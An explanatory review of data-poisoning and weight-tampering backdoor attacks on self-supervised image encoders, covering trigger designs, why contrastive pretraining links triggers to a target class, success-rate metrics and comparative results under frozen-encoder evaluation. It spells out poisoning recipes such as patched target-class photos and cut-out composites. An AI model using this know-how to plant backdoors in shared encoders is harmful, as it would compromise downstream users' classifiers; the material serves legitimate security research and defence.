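# Do backdoors planted in self-supervised pretraining data survive linear probing and fine-tuning?

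## What is a pretraining backdoor, and how is a classifier built on a pretrained encoder?

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that makes the network give the answer an attacker wants when an input contains a signal the attacker chose in advance, called the trigger. The network handles other inputs normally. In image classifiers, the trigger is usually a small coloured patch or a faint pattern across the whole picture, and the answer the attacker wants is one category, called the target class. A pretraining backdoor is planted while the network is still learning from unlabelled images, and people who later build on the network may never see the data the attacker tampered with.

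Unlabeled photographs are plentiful on the web, but a person has to look at each one to label it. Developers therefore start by training an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. In self-supervised pretraining, the encoder learns to do this from unlabeled images alone. A user with their own task (the downstream task) then puts a small classifier, the head, on top of the features and trains it with a modest number of labeled images. A backdoor planted during pretraining matters to anyone who downloads the encoder only if it still works in the finished classifier.

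### One attack from start to finish

*Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) described the first attack that works this way purely through unlabeled images. In one experiment, the target class is Rottweiler. The attacker takes photographs of Rottweilers, pastes a square patch of coloured blotches at a random spot in each, and puts them on public websites. A developer's scraping script collects them along with other images. Nobody checks the collection, because checking so many images by hand would take about as much work as labeling them. The developer pretrains an encoder on all the images in the usual way and publishes it.

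A user downloads the encoder and trains a head on correctly labeled photographs without the patch. The resulting classifier does about as well as any other on normal test images. But if the attacker pastes the patch onto a photograph of a cat or a truck, the classifier will tend to label the image "Rottweiler".

To simulate this, Saha and colleagues used ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of the ImageNet photo collection with about 1,300 training images per category. They pasted a 50-by-50-pixel patch onto about 650 Rottweiler images, which is half the category and 0.5 percent of the dataset. They then trained the head on only 1 or 10 percent of the labels. At 1 percent, this is roughly 13 images per category, which they kept separate from the poisoned ones.

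The attacker marks real Rottweilers because unlabeled data has no labels to falsify. In attacks on ordinary supervised training, the attacker can put the patch on cats and label them "Rottweiler". Here, the attacker makes the patch and the dogs occur together so that the encoder gives them similar features, and the head inherits the association. The trigger does not have to be visible. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, built one by strengthening chosen frequencies in an image's colour channels. By default they made the pattern twice as strong at test time as in the poisoned training images, so a success rate from their attack can only be interpreted alongside the trigger strength that produced it.

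### How an encoder learns without labels

Most of the encoders in this literature come from contrastive pretraining or a close relative of it. The training program makes two altered copies of an image, called views, and adjusts the encoder until both views get similar features. In SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, the alterations are random crops, colour distortions and blur. A batch of N images yields 2N views. For each view, the other view of the same image is the match, and the remaining 2(N − 1) views are non-matches that the encoder should push away. The loss for a matching pair i and j is

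$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity, τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar pairs, and each z is the output of a small add-on network that developers throw away after pretraining. (That add-on has the confusing name "projection head"; it has nothing to do with the head a user trains later.) MoCo, from *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), draws its non-matches from a queue of stored features, which a second, slowly changing encoder supplies. BYOL, from *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), does without non-matches altogether: one network learns to predict the features that another network gives to the other view.

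*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing the pixels of an image with about three quarters of it hidden. Unlike contrastive training, this method doesn't train the encoder to give two views of an image similar representations, so a finding about contrastive encoders may not hold for masked autoencoders.

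### Which weights move

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) write the classifier as f(x) = vᵀg_B(x), where g_B is the encoder with weights B and v is the head. The adaptation methods differ in which of B and v the user's training may change.

In frozen-encoder evaluation, B stays at its pretrained value and training changes only the head. If the head is a single linear layer, this is called linear probing or linear evaluation. Researchers adopted it as a test of how good an encoder's features are because it takes little compute. Linear probing changes very little of the classifier. ResNet-18, the small image network used in many backdoor experiments, has about 11 million weights and produces 512 features per image, while a linear head for 100 categories has about 51,000 weights.

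Some researchers put a larger head on the frozen encoder. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) used one with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, and Li and colleagues used one with a hidden layer of 128 units. Such a head can separate categories that no linear layer could, but it still receives the features the pretrained encoder produces. For an image with the trigger, those are the features the attacker arranged.

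Full fine-tuning trains v and B together, starting from the pretrained values. Training on the user's labeled images therefore changes the encoder's features. This can change the encoder's response to the trigger even though none of the images contains it, so a backdoor could look strong under linear probing and weak after full fine-tuning.

A user can also tune only some of the encoder's layers. He and colleagues describe a scale for an encoder with 24 blocks of layers, from tuning no blocks, which is linear probing, to tuning all 24, which is full fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues recommend training the head alone first and then training all the weights. This is still full fine-tuning in the end, but it disturbs the features much less than starting with a random head does.

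Researchers don't always use separate terms for linear probing and full fine-tuning. Many write "fine-tuning" even when they train only the head. Li and colleagues use the word for both "classifier-only" and "full-model" tuning, and elsewhere write that the victim "fine-tunes the downstream classifier", which leaves it unclear whether the encoder is also trained. Some recent work does separate the terms. For example, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) distinguish "linear evaluation" from "full fine-tuning" in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*.

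Some papers also use "fine-tune" for the step that inserts the backdoor. Jia and colleagues "fine-tune" a clean encoder to insert theirs. In a table in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the entry "finetune" next to CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions, means further training on poisoned image–caption pairs. The high success rate in that row could be mistaken for proof that a backdoor survives fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning is what inserted it. For every result, readers need to check which weights changed and on whose data.

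### Poisoned data and tampered weights

The Rottweiler attack is a data-poisoning attack, in which the attacker adds or alters pretraining images but has no control over training. In a weight-tampering attack, the attacker trains or edits the encoder and releases it. In *DEFUSE*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish data poisoning from "training manipulation", and *FIDA* (2026) uses the term "model injection" for attacks on the weights.

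BadEncoder, an attack by Jia and colleagues, shows what an attacker can do with the extra access. The attacker starts with a clean encoder, a pool of unlabeled images, and as little as one reference photograph of the target class, which can come from the internet. The attacker then uses gradient descent to modify the encoder toward three goals at once. Images with the trigger should get features close to those of the reference photograph. The reference photograph should keep its original features, so that a head trained later still recognises it. Clean images should also keep their original features, so that nobody notices a loss of accuracy. The attacker then republishes the modified encoder, for instance on GitHub.

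A data poisoner can't set any of these goals directly and must rely on the developer's ordinary training loss to bring triggered images and the target class together. In the Noisy Alignment paper, Chen and colleagues therefore call attacks that control training "oracle" attacks and treat them as an upper bound on what poisoning can do. The bound doesn't always hold in practice, since their own poisoning attack beat BadEncoder with three of four pretraining methods on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10.

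An attacker who controls the weights can also plan for what the user will do next. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents an attack that trains a backdoor into a vision encoder and suppresses it before release. The user's own full fine-tuning is then meant to activate it. The paper also describes an older attack, Latent Backdoor, which hides the backdoor in layers the attacker expects the user to freeze. If a backdoor like these survives fine-tuning, that does not show that one planted with a few hundred patched dog photographs would be equally durable, because these attacks were designed with fine-tuning in mind.

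Inferring from data poisoning to weight tampering is somewhat safer than the reverse. Anyone who controls training can also train on poisoned images, so if a poisoned backdoor survives, a weight tamperer could achieve at least as much. If the poisoned backdoor fades, a tampered one may still last. If a BadEncoder-style backdoor fades, that doesn't show whether a poisoned one would, because BadEncoder edits a finished encoder, whereas poisoned images shape the features throughout pretraining.

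### Measuring a backdoor

Clean accuracy is the share of normal test images, without the trigger, that the classifier gets right. The attacker wants it to be the same as it would be without the attack. Papers abbreviate it differently, and "BA" doesn't always refer to it. Jia and colleagues use "BA" for the backdoored classifier's accuracy on clean images, so a high value means a stealthy attack. In the Noisy Alignment results, "BA" evidently means accuracy on images with the trigger, so a low value is consistent with a successful attack.

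The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the classifier assigns to the target class. The flip rate is stricter. It is the share of images from other classes that the classifier keeps out of the target class when they are clean and puts into it once the trigger is added. Suppose a test set has 100 images, 10 of which really belong to the target class, and the classifier behaves like this:

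| Test images | Target-class answers, clean | Target-class answers, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the target class | 9 | 10 |
| 90 from other classes | 5 | 50 |

The ASR is 60 percent, or 60 out of 100 images. Ten of those 60 images already belong to the target class. Excluding that class lowers the rate to 50 out of 90, about 56 percent. If the 50 include the five images that the classifier already got wrong, the trigger changed the answer for only 45, so the flip rate is 45 out of 90, or 50 percent. A trigger with no effect would have an ASR of 14 percent on this test set and a flip rate of zero.

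Researchers use different denominators for the ASR. Jia and colleagues count all triggered test images. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) and *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) count only images from outside the target class. Saha and colleagues mostly report the raw number of false positives, meaning images from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target class. Their validation set has 50 images in each of 100 categories, so dividing that number by the 4,950 images outside the target class gives a rate.

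An ASR also needs to be compared with the clean-encoder baseline, which is the ASR that the same trigger achieves when the encoder was never poisoned and the user trains the head in the same way. This baseline can be far from zero. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, Jia and colleagues measured a baseline of about 38 percent for one encoder because their target digit was the most common one in the data. Ordinary confusion between similar classes also matters. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), which studies supervised classifiers with clean training labels, reports that 0.1 percent of triggered trucks were classified as deer, but 6.1 percent of triggered dogs were classified as cats.

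The flip rate excludes mistakes the classifier made before the trigger was added, but the clean-encoder baseline is still needed. A patch may cover the object in the picture, or a pattern may resemble the target class, and either can flip answers on a clean encoder. In the Noisy Alignment work, Chen and colleagues found that one rival attack's trigger scored 80 to 90 percent without any backdoor training. The most informative comparison is therefore between the flip rates of the poisoned and clean encoders, measured with the same labeled images and the same trigger.

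These target-class rates apply only if the user's task includes the target class. A traffic-sign classifier, for example, has no "Rottweiler" class. For encoders transferred to a different dataset, Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy falls when the trigger is present. This measures damage to the classifier, but not whether the attacker can choose which wrong answer it gives.

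## How does a classifier trained on clean labels come to obey the trigger?

The user's labeled images contain no trigger, so training the head cannot link the trigger to the target class, and the link must already be in the features. The head learns which label goes with each region of feature space. If pretraining has put triggered images in the same region as clean images of Rottweilers, a head that recognises Rottweilers will also label a cat with the trigger patch as a Rottweiler.

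Pretraining can give a patched cat a feature close to those of Rottweilers, even though the attacker patched only Rottweilers. To give two views of a patched Rottweiler similar features, the encoder can use anything the views share, which often includes both the dog and the patch. The patch is easy to learn because it looks much the same in every photograph, while the dogs vary. Over many such images, part of each feature comes to reflect the dog and part the patch, and the patch's part comes to resemble the dog's. When a cat is patched later, its feature reflects both the cat and the patch, and if the patch's part is large enough, the feature falls among those of the Rottweilers.

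There is good evidence that a poisoned encoder comes to represent the patch and the dog similarly, though it could have represented them as two unrelated things that happen to appear together. Saha and colleagues plotted the features of 50 patched images among clean images from ten categories. With a clean encoder, the patched images were scattered across the plot. With a poisoned one, they gathered near the target class. When the team attacked an encoder trained on the full 1,000-category ImageNet, with Rottweiler as the target, the five most common wrong answers for patched images were all dog breeds, including Doberman and Rottweiler, as one would expect if the patch moves an image into a region of similar dogs. Researchers disagree about how pretraining causes this.

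### A lower bound on the similarity

Li and colleagues give the most explicit account, as part of their work on CTRL, the frequency-pattern attack. Write f for the encoder alone, x for a clean image of the target class, r for the trigger and x\* for the image with the trigger added. All features have length 1, so the dot product of two features is their cosine similarity: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated. The central assumption is that a triggered image's feature is a weighted mix,

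$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\, f(r),$$

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the trigger. Let a superscript plus mark the second view of the same thing. The similarity that pretraining tries to raise is then

$$f(x_*)^\top f(x_*^+) = (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^\top f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^\top f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)^\top f(r^+) + f(r)^\top f(x^+)\right].$$

The first term compares dog with dog, the second compares trigger with trigger, and the bracket compares trigger with dog. Suppose training has raised the total to at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small shortfall. The dot products in the first two terms cannot exceed 1, so together those terms contribute at most (1−α)² + α², which is less than 1. The bracket has to supply the rest, and this forces

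$$f(x)^\top f(r) \ge 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

Now add the trigger to an image x̃ from another class, say a cat. Its feature is (1−α)f(x̃) + αf(r). Li and colleagues assume that clean cats and clean Rottweilers have unrelated features on average, so the cat's part adds nothing to the similarity with Rottweilers. The trigger's part gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\tilde{x}_*)^\top f(x)\right] \ge \alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}.$$

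If α = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, the trigger's similarity to the target class, Rottweilers, is at least 1 − 0.1/0.48, or about 0.79. The triggered cat's similarity to Rottweilers is then at least 0.6 × 0.79, or about 0.475. Its similarity to other cats is about 0.4, if clean cats have nearly identical features and the trigger is unrelated to them. A head that picks the most similar class will therefore classify the image as a Rottweiler.

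With α = 0.5, the bound drops to 0.4 and the similarity to cats rises to 0.5, so the bound no longer guarantees a flip. Even a trigger whose feature matched the Rottweilers' exactly would only tie at 0.5. For ε = 0.1, the guarantee holds when α is between about 0.56 and 0.94.

| Trigger weight α | Guaranteed similarity to the target class | Similarity to the image's own class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
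| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.475 | 0.40 |
| 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | below 0 | 0.05 |

The bound peaks near α = 0.78 and then falls. Li and colleagues conclude that too strong a trigger weakens the entanglement, or closeness, between triggered and target-class images. But a falling lower bound only weakens the guarantee, and the actual similarity could stay high. Their experiment is better evidence. They varied the strength of the CTRL pattern and, for each of 1,000 triggered images, found the 100 nearest clean images in feature space. As the trigger got stronger, the share of those neighbours in the target class, which they call the entanglement ratio, rose from 0 to 100 percent and then fell back to 0. The ASR also rose and then fell, though its decline came a little later.

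A plausible reason for the fall is that a very strong trigger masks the dog in the poisoned photographs, so pretraining has few features of the dog to link to the trigger.

### Where the assumptions are doubtful

The derivation's conclusion depends on the mixing rule more than it appears to. A mix of two length-1 vectors is shorter than 1 unless both point the same way, so the two views of a poisoned image can reach a similarity near 1 only if the trigger and the dog already have nearly the same features, which is the conclusion. But training with cosine similarity rescales every feature to length 1. After rescaling, two views with the same proportions of dog and trigger match perfectly even if f(x) and f(r) are at right angles, so the loss does not push them together.

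The encoder does have a reason to move the trigger's features toward the dog's if the two crops contain them in different proportions. Suppose one crop is nine-tenths trigger and one-tenth dog, and the other is the reverse. If the trigger and the dog have unrelated features, the similarity of the two crops after rescaling is only about 0.22, and the encoder can raise it by bringing those features closer together. The derivation leaves out this difference between crops, though it may be why many of these attacks work.

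The proof also links the trigger to the photographs the attacker poisoned, and extending the link to Rottweilers in general requires all Rottweilers to have similar features. Li and colleagues treat cats and Rottweilers as unrelated because contrastive training pushes different images apart, but the same reasoning would make photographs of two different Rottweilers unrelated. Good encoders do group images by class in practice, or linear probing would not work, but the proof needs this as an extra assumption.

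Finally, the proof assumes that the trigger's features are identical in both views. CTRL's trigger survives only some of the alterations used to create views, although the standard explanation, repeated in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026), is that triggers survive them. The pretraining recipe of Li and colleagues turns about one view in five gray, which removes CTRL's pattern because it sits in the image's colour channels. Their recipe also omits blur, a common alteration. In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added Gaussian blur on ImageNet-100, and CTRL's ASR fell from 35.6 to 1.0 percent, which is chance level for 100 classes.

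A trigger can also fail because it looks too much like the ordinary alterations that pretraining applies to images. Pretraining teaches an encoder to disregard these alterations, so it may learn to disregard the trigger too. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) argues that existing triggers overlap with the colour changes used in pretraining. In *DSBA* (2026), a classifier trained to distinguish CTRL's triggered images from ordinary altered ones could not do so.

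### Which views have to contain the trigger?

Saha and colleagues explain their attack without the mixing model. They think the encoder builds a detector for the patch because the patch makes it easy to match two views. The patch appears only with the target class, so the encoder learns it as part of that class's context, much as it might learn to associate boats with water. At test time the detector responds so strongly that the rest of the picture hardly matters.

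Saha and colleagues tested this explanation against a rival one, that the attack works because one view sometimes contains the patch while the other doesn't. In an ordinary run with MoCo v2, the patch produced an average of 461 false positives out of 4,950. They then changed the training program so that one view came from the patched photograph and the other from the clean original. False positives fell to 52, compared with 23 for an encoder that was never poisoned. Adding patched images from random categories, with the patch available to both views, did not restore the attack, and the count was 47. They conclude that the attack probably does not depend on the patch being in only one view.

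Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, design their attack so that the two crops compared during pretraining show different things. In their account, the best case is one crop that contains the trigger without the target object and another that contains the object without the trigger. Pretraining then has to give the trigger and the object similar features, because there is nothing else to match. They argue that pasting the trigger directly onto the object creates only a weak association. Instead, they place a cut-out of the object in a corner of an unrelated background picture about twice its size and put the trigger in the middle of the remaining space, which maximizes the chance that one crop contains only the trigger and the other only the object.

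The control by Saha and colleagues does not rule this out. It mostly paired a patched view of a dog with an unpatched view of the same dog, and an encoder can match those views by ignoring the patch. The patch covered only about 5 percent of the photograph, so a crop that contained it usually contained much of the dog too. If one crop shows only the patch and the other only the dog, an encoder that ignores the patch has nothing to match. Saha and colleagues did not test that pairing separately.

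Zhang and colleagues tested the reverse by changing pretraining so that both crops came from neighbouring parts of the picture and tended to contain the same thing. This reduced the attack's success but also made the encoder less useful. The result supports their account of their attack, but the account can't fully explain CTRL, whose pattern covers the whole picture and so appears in crops of the dog too.

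Both accounts depend on training that matches two views. Consistent with this, poisoning had only a small effect on two older methods that do not match views. Jigsaw trains a network to put shuffled pieces of an image in order, and RotNet trains it to recognise how far an image has been rotated. Saha and colleagues found that poisoning raised false positives from 47 to 58 for Jigsaw and from 49 to 63 for RotNet. However, these encoders reached only about 20 percent accuracy on clean images, compared with 50 percent for MoCo v2, so their weak features may partly explain the small increases.

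### Suppressing the rest of the picture

Chen and colleagues point to something that both accounts neglect. A triggered panda still looks like a panda, and its own features can outweigh the trigger's. Let u be the feature of a clean target-class image, scaled to length 1, and let v be the feature of a triggered image from another class. They split v into two parts:

$$v = (v^\top u)\,u + v_\perp.$$

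The first part points in the target's direction. The second, v⊥, is at right angles to it and contains everything else the encoder extracted, including the panda. With a = vᵀu, the similarity between the triggered image and the target is

$$\cos(v,u) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + \lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}}.$$

An attacker can raise the similarity by increasing a or shrinking v⊥. If a is 0.5 and v⊥ has length 0.87, the similarity is 0.5. If a stays at 0.5 and the length of v⊥ shrinks to 0.2, the similarity rises to 0.93.

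An attacker who patches only Rottweilers has no direct way to shrink v⊥. No patched panda appears in pretraining, so nothing trains the encoder to discard the panda's features when the patch is present. BadEncoder can train for this directly, because its loss makes triggered images of all kinds match a reference photograph. Chen and colleagues imitate this with poisoned data alone. Each of their poisoned images places a triggered photograph of something else, such as a panda, beside a photograph of the target class. When one random crop falls on each half, pretraining treats the triggered panda and the Rottweiler as two views of one image, and the encoder can match them only by discarding the features that identify the panda.

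Chen and colleagues also tried a version in which they controlled the pairing during training, and there the features of triggered images did collapse in the directions other than u. They separately required every crop to cover at least 80 percent of the picture, so that a crop could no longer fall on one half alone. The ASR fell from 82.3 to 0.5 percent, and clean accuracy fell from 66.1 to 42.9 percent. This confirms that the attack relies on separate crops, but not how much of the attack's strength comes from suppressing the panda, because the same crops also pair the trigger directly with the target class. They only hypothesize that earlier attacks were weaker because they lacked this suppression.

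### Supervised and contrastive backdoors in feature space

Ordinary supervised training can produce a backdoor without this closeness. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised and contrastive training by adding the same frequency trigger to target-class images and training networks with and without labels. Poisoned images and clean target-class images formed two well-separated clusters with the same label in the supervised networks, but overlapped in the contrastive encoders.

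To measure the overlap, they found the nearest neighbours of 1,000 clean target-class images in a pool with 800 images from every class and 800 poisoned images. This entanglement ratio differs slightly from the one in the CTRL work because it starts from clean images and counts poisoned neighbours. In supervised networks, poisoned images were about as common among the neighbours as images from any unrelated class, but in contrastive encoders they were far more common. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, poisoned images made up about 31 percent of the neighbours, roughly the same share as clean images of the target class.

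The learning curves differ too. In supervised training, the loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean ones, and in some cases dropped to almost zero within the first few epochs (passes through the data). The network had learned a shortcut from trigger to label. In contrastive training, both losses fell at a similar pace. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the labels. A supervised network can learn the trigger from the poisoned images and the look of the target class from the clean ones, because the label connects the two. A contrastive encoder has no labels, so it must learn both from the same poisoned images.

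This also explains why a stronger trigger helps supervised attacks but can ruin self-supervised ones. Supervised attacks reached an ASR near 100 percent and stayed there as the trigger grew. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, ASR fell from 57 percent with a patch 5 pixels wide to 0.1 percent with one 10 pixels wide.

Sun and colleagues doubt that the usual attacks achieve much entanglement. Throughout SimCLR pretraining on CIFAR-10, they measured the similarity between the average triggered image and the average target-class image. It stayed low for both the patch attack of Saha and colleagues and CTRL. They attribute this to the part of the loss that pushes different images apart. An encoder that gives the patch a lot of weight makes two different images of patched Rottweilers too similar, so the loss discourages the encoder from giving the patch the weight that the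 attack needs.

This finding conflicts less with the overlap than it appears to. In Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, CTRL succeeded on only 32 percent of triggered images, against 85 percent in the original work, so the low similarity accompanied a weak attack. Sun and colleagues designed a trigger that stays close to the target class throughout pretraining, and it succeeded far more often. However, part of that closeness comes from the trigger itself. This is the rival trigger that Chen and colleagues found to score highly even on clean encoders.

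A successful contrastive backdoor groups triggered images tightly within or beside the more spread-out target class, so they can still be distinguished from clean images even where the two overlap. In the comparison study, Li and colleagues found that triggered images form a much denser cluster than any clean class. A program that looked for dense clusters found 99.6 percent of the poisoned training images without flagging a clean one. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, used the same tendency against patch triggers. Their program sorts the training images into 1,000 clusters, cuts out the patch that most influences an image's cluster, pastes it onto other images and counts how many move to that cluster. The full defence found about 98 percent of the poisoned images, although nearly half of what it removed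 was clean. The search failed on MoCo v2 with a ResNet-18, where the attack was too weak to detect.

### What a frozen encoder passes on to the head

A linear head gives each class k a score w_kᵀf(x) + b_k and predicts the class with the highest score. Training on clean images moves the "Rottweiler" weights toward the features that Rottweilers share. It doesn't change f, so a cat image with the trigger has the same features before and after training, and no labeled example penalizes a high Rottweiler score for that image. If the features of triggered images cluster well inside the Rottweiler region, almost any head that classifies Rottweilers correctly should also classify triggered images as Rottweilers.

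If triggered inputs cluster near the edge of the target class, the result should depend on exactly where the head draws the boundary. In the worked example with α = 0.6, the guaranteed similarity to Rottweilers exceeded the similarity to cats by only 0.075. Two heads with almost the same clean accuracy could then classify triggered inputs quite differently.

Li and colleagues trained classifier heads on features from several depths of a poisoned ResNet-18. Partway through the second of the network's four stages, the classifier had 64.5 percent clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 15.2 percent. At the end of the network, these rose to 83.1 and 86.4 percent. The backdoor got stronger as the features became more useful for telling classes apart, as one would expect if a head that learns to recognize a class also learns to respond to the trigger.

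A head with hidden layers could in principle draw a boundary around the dense cluster and give it another label. But none of the user's clean images fall inside the cluster, so training does not push the head to learn that boundary.

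## How strong are these backdoors when the encoder is frozen?

With the encoder frozen, published success rates for data poisoning range from about chance to almost 100 percent. The same attack on the same dataset can score 5 percent in one paper and 50 percent in another. The rates vary partly because the attacks differ and partly because papers make different choices about pretraining, the target class and scoring. The experiments compared here train the encoder and the head on the same dataset, so their results don't include any weakening of the backdoor from a change of dataset.

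### The first measurements

Saha and colleagues ran their patch attack ten times on ImageNet-100, each time with a different target class and a different patch, a random 4-by-4 grid of colours. As in the Rottweiler example, they poisoned 0.5 percent of the data. They pretrained ResNet-18 encoders for 200 epochs and, for the results below, trained a linear head on 1 percent of the labels. Besides MoCo v2 and BYOL, they tested MSF, a variant of BYOL that also pulls an image's features toward those of its nearest neighbours.

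Their false positives, out of 4,950 images, convert to these rates:

| Pretraining method | Mean false positives, clean encoder | Mean false positives, poisoned encoder | Mean rate, poisoned encoder | Range over the ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 9% | 2–30% |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 29% | 6–74% |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 17% | 0.3–51% |

The clean-encoder baseline is below half a percent in every row, so nearly all of the effect comes from the poisoning. The ranges are wide, though. With BYOL, the trigger caused 289 images to be classified as "vacuum cleaner" in one run and 3,682 as "gas mask" in another. Every class had its own patch, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the class or the patch caused the difference.

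The trigger can also reduce accuracy even when it causes few false positives for the attacker's target class. When the target was Rottweiler, the poisoned MSF encoder produced only 14 false positives, about the same as a clean one. But accuracy on patched images was 39 percent, compared with 54 percent for the clean encoder.

The backdoor's strength depends heavily on how many photographs are poisoned. With MoCo v2, patching every photograph of the target class (1 percent of the data) raised the mean to 1,683 false positives, or 34 percent, more than triple the effect of poisoning half as many. Poisoning 0.05 percent of the data, about 65 photographs, left the count almost as low as for a clean encoder.

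In an attack on the full ImageNet, the team added the trigger to every Rottweiler image, which poisoned only 0.1 percent of the data. The trigger produced 1,013 false positives, or 2 percent of the images outside the class, compared with 52 for a clean encoder. These false positives don't include the many images classified as other dog breeds.

### Three stronger attacks, as their inventors reported them

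Later teams reported much higher rates, but they changed the head, the amount of poison and the pretraining method along with the attack.

| Attack | Poisoned share | Pretraining | Head | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 1% | SimCLR / BYOL / SimSiam | Two layers | 85 / 62 / 75% | 20 / 38 / 39% |
| CorruptEncoder | 0.5% | MoCo v2 | Linear | – | 96% |
| BLTO | 1% | SimCLR / BYOL / SimSiam | Nearest neighbours | 91 / 95 / 85% | 96 / 100 / 99% |

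(SimSiam is a simplified relative of BYOL.)

CTRL, the frequency-pattern attack by Li and colleagues, was tested on ImageNet-100 images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, on which the classifiers were only 40 to 46 percent accurate. The attack's success depended heavily on the encoder's architecture. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, it succeeded 85 percent of the time against a ResNet-18 but only 38 percent against ShuffleNet-V2, a network designed for small devices.

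CorruptEncoder, the cut-out attack by Zhang and colleagues, needs only three photographs of the target class, from which the team built 650 poisoned images. Its 96 percent success rate is a mean over three trials, compared with 0.4 percent without an attack. An earlier version of the paper, *CorruptEncoder* (2022), specifies that the head was trained on 10 percent of the images in each class.

In BLTO (bi-level trigger optimization), an attack by Sun and colleagues, the attacker trains a small network to generate the trigger by alternating between two steps. In the inner step, the attacker pretrains a stand-in encoder on poisoned data, as a developer would. In the outer step, the attacker adjusts the generator so that the encoder gives triggered images features close to those of the target class. The resulting pattern covers the whole picture and differs from image to image, but changes no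 colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

By default, Sun and colleagues assigned each test image the most common label among its nearest neighbours in feature space, using the whole clean training set as the labeled examples. This is still a frozen-encoder evaluation, but the classifier has no trained weights. A 99 percent success rate with this classifier is therefore not directly comparable to the 9 percent that Saha and colleagues measured with a linear head and 1 percent of the labels.

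### Five attacks under the same conditions

Each of those papers introduces an attack and reports that it outperforms the attacks it is compared with. Chen and colleagues were also evaluating their own attack, Noisy Alignment, but their comparison is the most useful because it tests five data-poisoning attacks with the same procedure. They pretrained ResNet-18 encoders for 300 epochs on ImageNet-100 with about 650 poisoned images, froze the encoders, and trained a linear head on each. They scored each encoder at the end of pretraining rather than picking the checkpoint where the attack did best. They used CorruptEncoder+, an improved version of CorruptEncoder that adds images pairing two photographs of the target class.

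| ASR on ImageNet-100 | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched photographs | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CTRL | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CorruptEncoder+ | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| BLTO | 45.1% | 77.6% | 31.6% | 51.0% |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |
| BadEncoder (weight tampering) | 97.1% | 98.4% | 94.2% | 95.1% |

The patch attack, the oldest and simplest, does much better here than in the original experiments. With BYOL, it comes within about a point of Noisy Alignment. CorruptEncoder+ falls well short of the 96 percent that Zhang and colleagues reported for the basic version, and CTRL fails completely. The ranking also depends on the pretraining method. CorruptEncoder+ beats the patch attack with MoCo v2 and SimCLR but does much worse with BYOL and SimSiam, so an attacker who doesn't know how the developer will pretrain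 can't rely on any one of these figures.

Chen and colleagues also trained a supervised network on the patched photographs, with their correct labels. On ImageNet-100, the trigger succeeded 24.8 percent of the time, less often than with any of the four self-supervised methods. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded more often with the supervised network, at 80.9 percent compared with 40 to 69 percent for the self-supervised encoders. So self-supervised pretraining isn't always more vulnerable than supervised training, even to the same attack.

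### Blur and trigger strength

CTRL's failure has a fairly clear cause. Chen and colleagues' pretraining included Gaussian blur, which had already defeated CTRL in the test by Sun and colleagues. On ImageNet-100 with MoCo v2, the classifier was 67.6 percent accurate both with and without the trigger, so the trigger had no measurable effect. When the team dropped blur on CIFAR-10, CTRL recovered:

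| CTRL's ASR on CIFAR-10 | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With blur | 11.2% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 22.0% |
| Without blur | 40.1% | 67.9% | 68.5% | 81.1% |

The SimCLR result without blur is close to the original 85 percent, perhaps partly because Chen and colleagues poisoned more of the data. They describe their roughly 2,500 poisoned images as 0.5 percent of CIFAR-10, but the training set has 50,000 images, so the share is 5 percent, five times that in the original CTRL experiments.

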